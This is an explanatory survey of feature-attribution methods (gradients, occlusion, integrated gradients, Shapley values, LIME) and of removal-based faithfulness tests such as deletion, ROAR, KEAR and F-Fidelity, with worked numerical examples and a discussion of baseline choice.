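# Open research problems in attribution-based explainability: metrics, baselines, uncertainty, text and time series

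## What an attribution is and which questions about it are open

An attribution explanation gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for its part in one prediction. When a bank's model turns down a loan, the scores might show that the applicant's debts contributed most to the refusal and a recent change of address contributed a little. When an image classifier labels a photograph "bird", every pixel gets a score, and software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture. Researchers call the scored inputs features. A feature can be a pixel or patch of an image, a token (a word or part of a word) in a text, a time point in a series, or a column in a table.

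Attribution methods belong to explainable AI, which tries to make opaque models understandable, and the best-known ones appeared between 2013 and 2017. Developers use them to find out what a model relies on. For example, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) scored the atoms of molecules for a network that predicts chemical activity. They noticed that several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they had different neighbours. This happened because of a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine data on the atoms with data on the bonds between them.

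Such successes are hard to generalize from, because different methods often give different scores for the same prediction. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows the maps that nine popular methods produce for a single picture of a bird, and the maps differ a great deal. There is no agreed way to tell which to believe.

### Five ways to compute the scores

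The trained model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns one number $f(x)$, such as the score of the class "bird". An attribution for that prediction is a vector $\phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d)$ with one number per feature. Some methods also need a second input $x'$, the explanation baseline, which represents the absence of information. For photographs, it is often an all-black image.

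The cheapest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes a little:

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from linear models, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Close to a given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. They took the absolute values of these derivatives, kept the largest across the colour channels, and called the result a saliency map. Such a map can miss an important feature when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the entire output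 comes from that feature.

Occlusion takes a feature away and measures the fall in the output:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct label dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden and a ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

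Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the input moves from $x'$ to $x$. The integral is the average gradient with respect to feature $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the feature's total change. For the network that levels off, with a baseline of 0, the path crosses the sloped part, so the feature gets a score of 1. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

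The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it shares out a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the effect of adding feature $i$ to a set that lacks it. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so the score is the feature's average effect over all orders. Few models accept inputs with missing features, so $v(S)$ needs a convention for handling them. The simplest sets every missing feature to its baseline value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of estimation methods that instead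 uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. Because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets (about a million for 20 features), exact calculation for an arbitrary model soon becomes impractical, and software estimates the scores from samples.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a small linear model to the behaviour of the large one near $x$. The procedure of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches off random sets of features, runs the model on each altered copy, and looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

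$$\sum_{m}\pi_x(z_m)\,\big(f(z_m)-g(m)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features stayed on, $z_m$ is the altered copy, and $D$ is a distance, so copies close to $x$ count for more. The term $\Omega$ keeps $g$ simple by capping the number of features it may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues' weights do not make these scores Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice of weights does when the penalty is dropped.

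### The same prediction, scored five times

Take $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,3)$, with $(0,0)$ as the explanation baseline. The output is $2+3=5$, and at the baseline it is 0.

The derivatives are $2+x_2$ and $x_1$, so the gradient gives (5, 1). For occlusion, setting $x_1$ to 0 brings the output down to 0, a fall of 5, and setting $x_2$ to 0 leaves 2, a fall of 3. Integrated gradients follows the path $(\alpha,3\alpha)$:

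$$\phi_1=1\cdot\int_0^1(2+3\alpha)\,d\alpha=3.5,\qquad \phi_2=3\cdot\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=1.5$$

The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be introduced. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 2, and $x_2$ then adds 3. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds nothing, and $x_1$ then adds 5. The averages are 3.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

LIME's answer depends on the weights given to the input and its perturbed copies. Suppose the intact input has weight 1, the two copies with one feature missing have weight 0.5 each, and the empty copy has weight 0.1. With an intercept and no cap on the number of features, the best linear fit is $-2+4.4m_1+2.4m_2$. With equal weights, the fit is $-0.75+3.5m_1+1.5m_2$.

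| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Question behind the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 1 | 6 | How fast does the output rise with each feature, starting from (1, 3)? |
| Occlusion | 5 | 3 | 8 | How far does the output fall if one feature goes back to 0 and the other stays? |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | How does the climb from 0 to 5 divide if both features grow together? |
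| Shapley value | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | How does it divide, on average, if the features arrive one at a time? |
| LIME (weights 1, 0.5, 0.1) | 4.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | Which linear model best imitates $f$ on copies with features missing? |

All of these numbers are correct, but they differ because the methods answer different questions. Nearly all the difference comes from the product $x_1x_2$, which equals 3 here and vanishes if either feature is removed. Occlusion credits each feature with the full 3, integrated gradients and the Shapley value credit each with half, and LIME, with these weights, credits each with 2.4. The gradient differs from all of these because it is a rate of change per unit of the feature rather than a share of the output.

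Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree here only because both split a product evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues show that they can differ, using the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the same input and baseline, where the output is 1. Along the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to it and the scores are (1, 0). The Shapley calculation changes the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. The minimum stays at 0 until both have changed, so the second feature is credited with the full 1 in each order, and the scores are (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

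### Scores that add up

The scores of integrated gradients and the Shapley value sum to 5 because both methods have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in the model's output. For the Shapley value, the effects of adding features in any one order sum to the whole change from the empty set to the full one, so their average over orders does too. SHAP's convention is to start from the model's average output, and Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe completeness as the nearest thing the field has to a universal target.

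Completeness matters most where the output is an amount, such as an insurance premium, and the scores have to account for all of it. It also helps catch numerical errors, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to use more steps along the path when the sum is wrong. But completeness fixes only the total, so in the worked example the scores (0, 5) would satisfy it, and so would (100, −95).

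### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Many papers call it "fidelity" or "correctness". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two.

An attribution can describe a model accurately yet seem unreasonable to a reader, and the reverse can also happen. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly, but LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which no reader would consider sensible reasons. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the explanation was very likely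 an accurate account of a model that relied on irrelevant words.

For the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see these highlights would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them that a prediction is wrong, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Good results with users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. In a courtroom, for example, a judge might mistake a persuasive explanation of a reoffending score for the model's actual reason.

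Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model and must leave something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This is sensible, but it requires a scale for measuring faithfulness, which they left as a challenge to the field.

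### Three things called "baseline"

The word "baseline" has three meanings in this literature, and Sarpong and Commey's survey uses all of them. The explanation baseline is the $x'$ in the formulas above, the input that a method compares with the input it explains. The evaluation baseline is whatever a tester substitutes for a removed feature when testing the method. The third meaning is a control explanation, a trivial explanation, such as a random ranking of the features, that a real method should outperform.

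All three kinds of baseline could appear in one experiment on the worked example. A tester computes integrated gradients from the explanation baseline (0, 0) and finds that $x_1$ ranks first. To check the ranking, the tester removes $x_1$ by replacing it with an evaluation baseline. If that baseline is 0, the output falls from 5 to 0, which seems to confirm the ranking. If it is 2, which might be the average value of $x_1$ in the data, the output rises to 10. The control explanation, a random ranking, is hard to beat here because it also puts $x_1$ first half the time. If a paper reports only "the baseline", readers have to guess which of the three it means.

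### Why nobody has the right answers

Checking whether an attribution is correct requires the true scores, which an ordinary trained model does not come with. The training data for an image classifier include the correct label for each image, but not which pixels the network learned to use.

People cannot supply the correct attribution, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human annotations show what ought to matter, which can differ from what the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss tests that measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. They give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where the scores also highlight the leaf. The method could be wrong, or the scores could equally be right because the network uses the background.

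Removing features and observing the output gives similarly ambiguous results. If the output drops, the feature may have been important, or the altered image may be so unlike the training data that the network's response is little evidence of the feature's importance. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

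In the worked example, the whole formula is known, but the correct scores are still open to dispute. Deng and colleagues assume that a single faithful attribution exists, so they take the disagreement among methods as a sign that some of them must be unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey reply in effect that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method depends on its own choice of comparison. They seem to be right for the product $x_1x_2$, but an attribution that gave $x_1$ a score of zero would still be a wrong answer to every question in the table.

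### The open questions

Researchers have not settled on a metric for deciding whether an attribution is faithful. The candidates are all indirect, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace those in use to three assumptions: that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Tests that delete features in order of their scores depend on the third assumption, which fails if a model multiplies even two features together. Terminology also varies between papers. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity. Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms instead of measurements, but other researchers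 later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) had to supply new grounds for the method in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. A November 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

The choice of baseline is just as unsettled. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the explanation baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. A near-zero score is not enough. Sundararajan and colleagues note that if the baseline were a photograph of a microscope, doctored so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, traces of the doctoring would show up in the attribution. Black images and pure noise both seem uninformative,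 but they may give different attributions. In the worked example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes integrated gradients from (3.5, 1.5) to (0, 3). The choice of evaluation baseline raises the same problem when attributions are tested.

A heat map also has no margin of error. LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to this noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Sampled Shapley values vary in the same way. A larger sample reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of weights or baseline, or from randomness in training. Training on the same data from a different random start produces a different model, perhaps with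 different scores. Sarpong and Commey list as an open problem whether an attribution should be a probability distribution instead of a vector, and what such a distribution would mean. Uncertainty attribution is a separate task, which scores features by how much they contribute to the uncertainty of a prediction.

Attributions are harder to define for text. No word lies halfway between "good" and "bad", so integrated gradients has to run its path through embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network. The baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, an embedding of all zeros, does not correspond to any valid input. Words also change each other's meaning, as "not" does in "not good", and separate scores for each token don't show this. For language models that write whole answers, researchers must also choose a single number $f(x)$ to explain and decide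 whether the features are tokens, sentences or entire documents in the prompt.

A single reading in a time series seldom means much alone. The shape of a heartbeat, for example, spans many neighbouring points with similar values. Occluding any one of them may barely change the output, because the neighbours still carry the information, so every point can score near zero. There is also no obvious way to mark a reading as absent when zero is an ordinary value, as it is for temperature in degrees Celsius. The analyst has to choose whether a feature is a point, a window or a recurring pattern before applying any of the five formulas.

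## Tests that remove features and watch the prediction

Since nobody has the true scores, researchers usually test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest, running the model again and recording how far the output falls. If the ranking is right, the output should fall sharply.

### Six metrics on a small model

Suppose an image classifier divides a picture into four patches. Write $x_i=1$ if patch $i$ is visible and $x_i=0$ if grey covers it, and let the probability of "bird" be

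$$f(x)=0.1+0.3x_1+0.2x_2+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3$$

The model outputs 0.9 for the intact picture and 0.1 for an all-grey one. Patch 4 has no effect. With the grey picture as the explanation baseline, the Shapley values are $\phi=(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.1,\,0)$, and these are the scores to test. Below, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the picture with the patches in $S$ greyed out, and $x_S$ is the picture with only those patches visible.

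Deletion greys out patches in order of score, highest first, and plots the output against the fraction removed. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, take the area under this curve as the metric, so lower is better:

$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 f(x_{\setminus S_t})\,dt$$

Here $S_t$ is the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the features. For the four patches, joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

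| Order of removal | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Random order, on average | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Lowest score first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

The Shapley ranking beats the random one, which serves as a control. The area is harder to interpret than it looks. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops detecting the bird entirely. This interpretation is exact only if the curve stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. In the example, the area is 0.30, but the output has already fallen by more than half when a quarter of the picture has been removed.

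Insertion starts from an empty picture and restores patches, highest score first, so a larger area is better. The outputs are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the area is 0.65. These are the outputs in the bottom row of the table in reverse order, because both procedures use the same pictures. In practice the pictures differ, since Petsiuk and colleagues delete to a constant colour but insert into a blurred copy of the photograph. They worried that the classifier might mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. RISE, the attribution method they were proposing, scores pixels by masking the picture at random, so it had some advantage on tests that also mask pixels.

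Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models in which an explanation can be a set $R$ of selected words:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R)$$

Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero or below. If $R$ contains patches 1 and 2, comprehensiveness is $0.9-0.2=0.7$ and sufficiency is $0.9-0.8=0.1$. When an attribution gives every word a score, ERASER selects the top-ranked words at several fractions and averages the results, which amounts to measuring the area above a deletion curve rather than below it.

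The four metrics so far use only the order of the scores. Infidelity also uses their size. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, draw a random change $I$ from a distribution $\mu$, subtract it from the input, and compare the fall that the scores predict with the fall that occurs:

$$\text{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

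Strictly, $\phi$ means scores per unit of input, but this makes no difference for patches that are either 0 or 1. If $\mu$ greys out one patch at a time, each equally often, the Shapley values predict falls of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The real falls are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the infidelity is 0.005. Occlusion scores are the real falls by definition, so they get a perfect 0. If $\mu$ instead always greys out the whole picture, the real fall is 0.8. The Shapley values predict this exactly, but the occlusion scores add up to 1.0, so their infidelity is 0.04.

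The choice of $\mu$ therefore largely determines which attribution method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient is optimal when $\mu$ makes tiny changes to one feature, occlusion when it removes one feature at a time, and the Shapley value when it weights subsets of features in a particular way. Sarpong and Commey describe the optimum as a generalized least-squares fit, which depends on where $\mu$ places its samples.

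Faithfulness correlation drops the squared error. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a subset size $k$ and correlate the summed scores with the fall in output:

$$\text{Faithfulness correlation}=\operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=k}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

The correlation over the six pairs of patches is 0.97. Doubling every score doesn't change the correlation, but it makes the predicted falls much too large and raises infidelity under single removals from 0.005 to 0.035. An input with 100 features has about 17 trillion subsets of size 10, so Bhatt and colleagues sample some at random and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

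*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations of a prediction in opposite orders.

### Half-erased inputs

All six metrics share the ambiguity noted earlier. A half-greyed photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and this alone may lower the model's output.

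Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and it labelled 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still present, and the original network's accuracy fell largely because it had not been trained on such images.

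A developer could exploit this reaction to make explanations look faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether a text has words missing and changes the model's behaviour only if it does. On Evidence Inference, a dataset about the results of clinical trials, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) stayed at 58.2, while the comprehensiveness of explanations based on its attention weights rose from 0.13 to 0.61. For random word rankings, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65, far above the 0.16 that LIME achieved on the unmodified model. A high score can therefore come entirely from how a model treats damaged inputs.

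### Removing, then retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed training on damaged inputs so that they are no longer unusual for the network. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training set and measures its accuracy on the damaged test set. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution, since removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest should remove the information the task requires.

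They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

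On photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) all did worse than a random ranking, at every fraction removed and on all three datasets. They did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the model. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not help either. Only two of its variants clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

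ROAR also requires a lot of computation. To test 18 attribution methods and control variants, Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. They also acknowledged a more basic limitation, that the retrained network is not the one the attributions explain. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't drop, the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

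### Leftover information and the handling of signs

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces the surprising result that integrated gradients score worse than chance to an unstated assumption in ROAR, that removing the most important features leaves almost nothing useful in the data. But an attribution describes what one trained model uses, and that model may not use everything in its data. A network retrained from scratch can learn from the features the first one ignored.

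Signed scores make the problem worse, because ROAR removes features from the highest score down and so keeps those with large negative scores. In a picture of a handwritten 7, for example, the strokes it shares with a 1 may have negative scores because they are evidence for a 1. ROAR keeps these strokes in pictures of a 7 but removes them from pictures of a 1, where their scores are positive. Among pictures that contain the strokes, the share that are 7s then rises from $\alpha$ to 1, so a retrained network can use the strokes to recognize a 7. Cai and colleagues proved that features of this kind become more informative about the label after removal.

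A feature that supports the correct class can still have a negative score. Classifiers convert raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one. If a feature raises the raw score of the correct class a little and the raw scores of other classes a lot, it lowers the probability of the correct class.

The fix is to reverse the order of removal. Keep-and-retrain (KEAR) deletes the lowest-ranked features and retrains on the rest, so high accuracy indicates a good attribution. KAFT needs less compute because it fine-tunes the original network, continuing from the existing weights, on 20% of the training images. KAFT-C fine-tunes only the last layer, with 10% of the images and a tenth of the training passes, so it is about 100 times faster than KEAR. Freezing the other layers also keeps the fine-tuned network close to the one that the attribution explains.

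The extended version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), gives the accuracies after 90% of the pixels are removed. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other two datasets contain small photographs.

| Test | Dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
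| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| KEAR (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| KAFT-C (higher is better) | MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

Every method does worse than the random ranking under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues had found, but better under the other two tests. Integrated gradients comes first each time in those two tests, although its lead under KEAR on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs.

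Hooker and colleagues had already tried keep-and-retrain and dismissed it because all the methods got similar scores. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to distinguish the methods better only because the comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which the sign problem doesn't affect. This would also help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the evidence for the new tests is weaker. Cai and colleagues judge the tests by whether they reproduce the ranking expected from theory, with integrated gradients ahead of SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad ahead of the plain gradient. A metric chosen because it agrees with a theory can't be independent evidence for that theory. Integrated gradients also has an advantage because its baseline is the same value that the test substitutes for removed pixels.

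Cai and colleagues got an unexpected result when they combined KAFT-C with a companion test, which removes pixels by the absolute value of their scores, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 21.5 and a version averaged over noisy inputs scored 30.1. On Swin-T, a transformer, the averaged version still scored 30.1, but plain integrated gradients fell to 3.3, and its curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a random ranking.

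One possible cause is that the output barely changes along most of the path from the baseline, so the average gradient mostly reflects these flat stretches. Another is that the effects of the inputs cancel. For $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, the two inputs stay equal all along the path, so both scores are zero even though changing either input alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off the line $x_1=x_2$.

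### Better scores from a blur

Another weakness of retraining is that an attribution map can score better without containing any more information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; latest version at a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. The blur had no access to the model or the data, yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. With ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce distortions from the removal itself, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81.

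The reason seems to be the shape of the removed region. Song and colleagues compared two control explanations on photographs of birds. Retrained accuracy was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies were 62% and 5%. A network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a large missing block removes whole parts of the bird. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the mask alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR scores, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may have come from the shape of the masks.

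Song and colleagues also give a two-feature example in which an explanation with no information about the model gets the better ROAR score. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be coin flips and let the label equal $x_1$. A faithful attribution highlights whichever feature the model relies on, while a fixed rule highlights $x_1$ for every model. With the fixed rule, ROAR always deletes the label's only source, so the retrained network can only guess. With the faithful attribution, $x_1$ remains whenever the model relied on $x_2$, so the retrained network can still predict the label and the ROAR score is worse.

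### Fine-tuning once, on random gaps

ROAR leaks information about the label because the attribution determines what the new network trains on. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning a single copy of the model on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of the features removed at random. Because no explanation guides the removal, the pattern of missing features cannot carry information about the label, and the same copy can be used to test every attribution method.

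The test then limits how much it removes, so that the copy never meets more missing features than it has practised with. Suppose the explanation consists of the top $s$ features out of $d$, and the tester would like to remove a share $\alpha$ of them. F-Fidelity removes a randomly chosen share

$$\alpha^{+}=\min\!\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\Big)$$

With 1,000 features and $\beta=0.1$, the copy has practised with up to 100 missing. If the explanation has 500 features and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the formula gives 0.2, so the test removes 100 of them instead of 250. The score over $n$ inputs is the average loss of accuracy:

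$$\text{FFid}^{+}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(f(\tilde{x}_i)=y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the input after random removal, and $f$ is the fine-tuned copy. A small loss is good on the companion score, $\text{FFid}^{-}$, which removes features outside the explanation.

To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they knew. They took the maps of an established method, such as Grad-CAM, which derives its map from a late layer of the network. They then added increasing amounts of noise, from none to 100%, to make six versions ranked from best to worst. For explanation sizes from 5 to 95% of the input, they calculated how well each metric recovered this order. In their convention, −1 is a perfect result for tests that remove the important features, and +1 means that the metric ranked the versions in exactly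 the reverse order. R-Fidelity, an earlier method, removes a random share of the explanation but does no fine-tuning.

| Maps with added noise | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
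| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row, while ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order. But R-Fidelity matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so partial removal seems to account for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning made a difference only in the hardest case, where the result was still just −0.60. On two text datasets, plain removal already recovered the order almost perfectly, leaving little room for improvement.

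When the tests removed the least important features first, all four metrics recovered the order perfectly in all four rows, even plain removal and ROAR. Because the correct order was known, this result independently supports the advice of Cai and colleagues to keep the top-ranked features instead of deleting them. However, telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easy, and a metric that can do it may still fail at what people usually want from it, which is to choose correctly between two different methods.

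### What a fall in the output is evidence for

In the four-patch example, covering patches 1 and 2 with grey lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to 0.2. This shows that the model's output depends on those patches under that intervention, even if the grey picture looks strange. The size of the drop does not establish how much the model relied on them in the intact picture, since a different filling might have produced a different drop. The test also does not confirm the individual scores, because any attribution that ranks the same two patches highest passes it.

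An unchanged prediction is harder to interpret than a fall. For $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Removing one feature at a time would therefore make both look irrelevant.

Retraining changes what the test measures, from the model's use of features to the information in the data. When a new network reaches 97% accuracy on digits without the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, the remaining pixels evidently still identify the digit, but the original network may have used the removed ones. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common notation for removal metrics because it intervenes on the model, while the other tests compare the responses of a fixed model. KAFT-C and F-Fidelity stay closer to the original network, but they still test a copy trained to handle missing features.

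## What to put in place of a removed feature

The drop measured in a removal test depends on what replaces the removed feature, just as attributions depend on their explanation baseline. Researchers have used black images, average colours, blurs, noise, other examples from the data and computer-generated images as both replacements and baselines.

### One prediction, four explanation baselines

For the earlier model $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_1x_2$ at $(1,3)$, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changed integrated gradients from (3.5, 1.5) to (0, 3). Only $x_2$ changes along the new path:

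$$\phi_1=(1-1)\int_0^1(2+3\alpha)\,d\alpha=0,\qquad \phi_2=(3-0)\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha=3$$

The factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for any feature that has its baseline value. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero, even if the network recognizes a crow by its colour.

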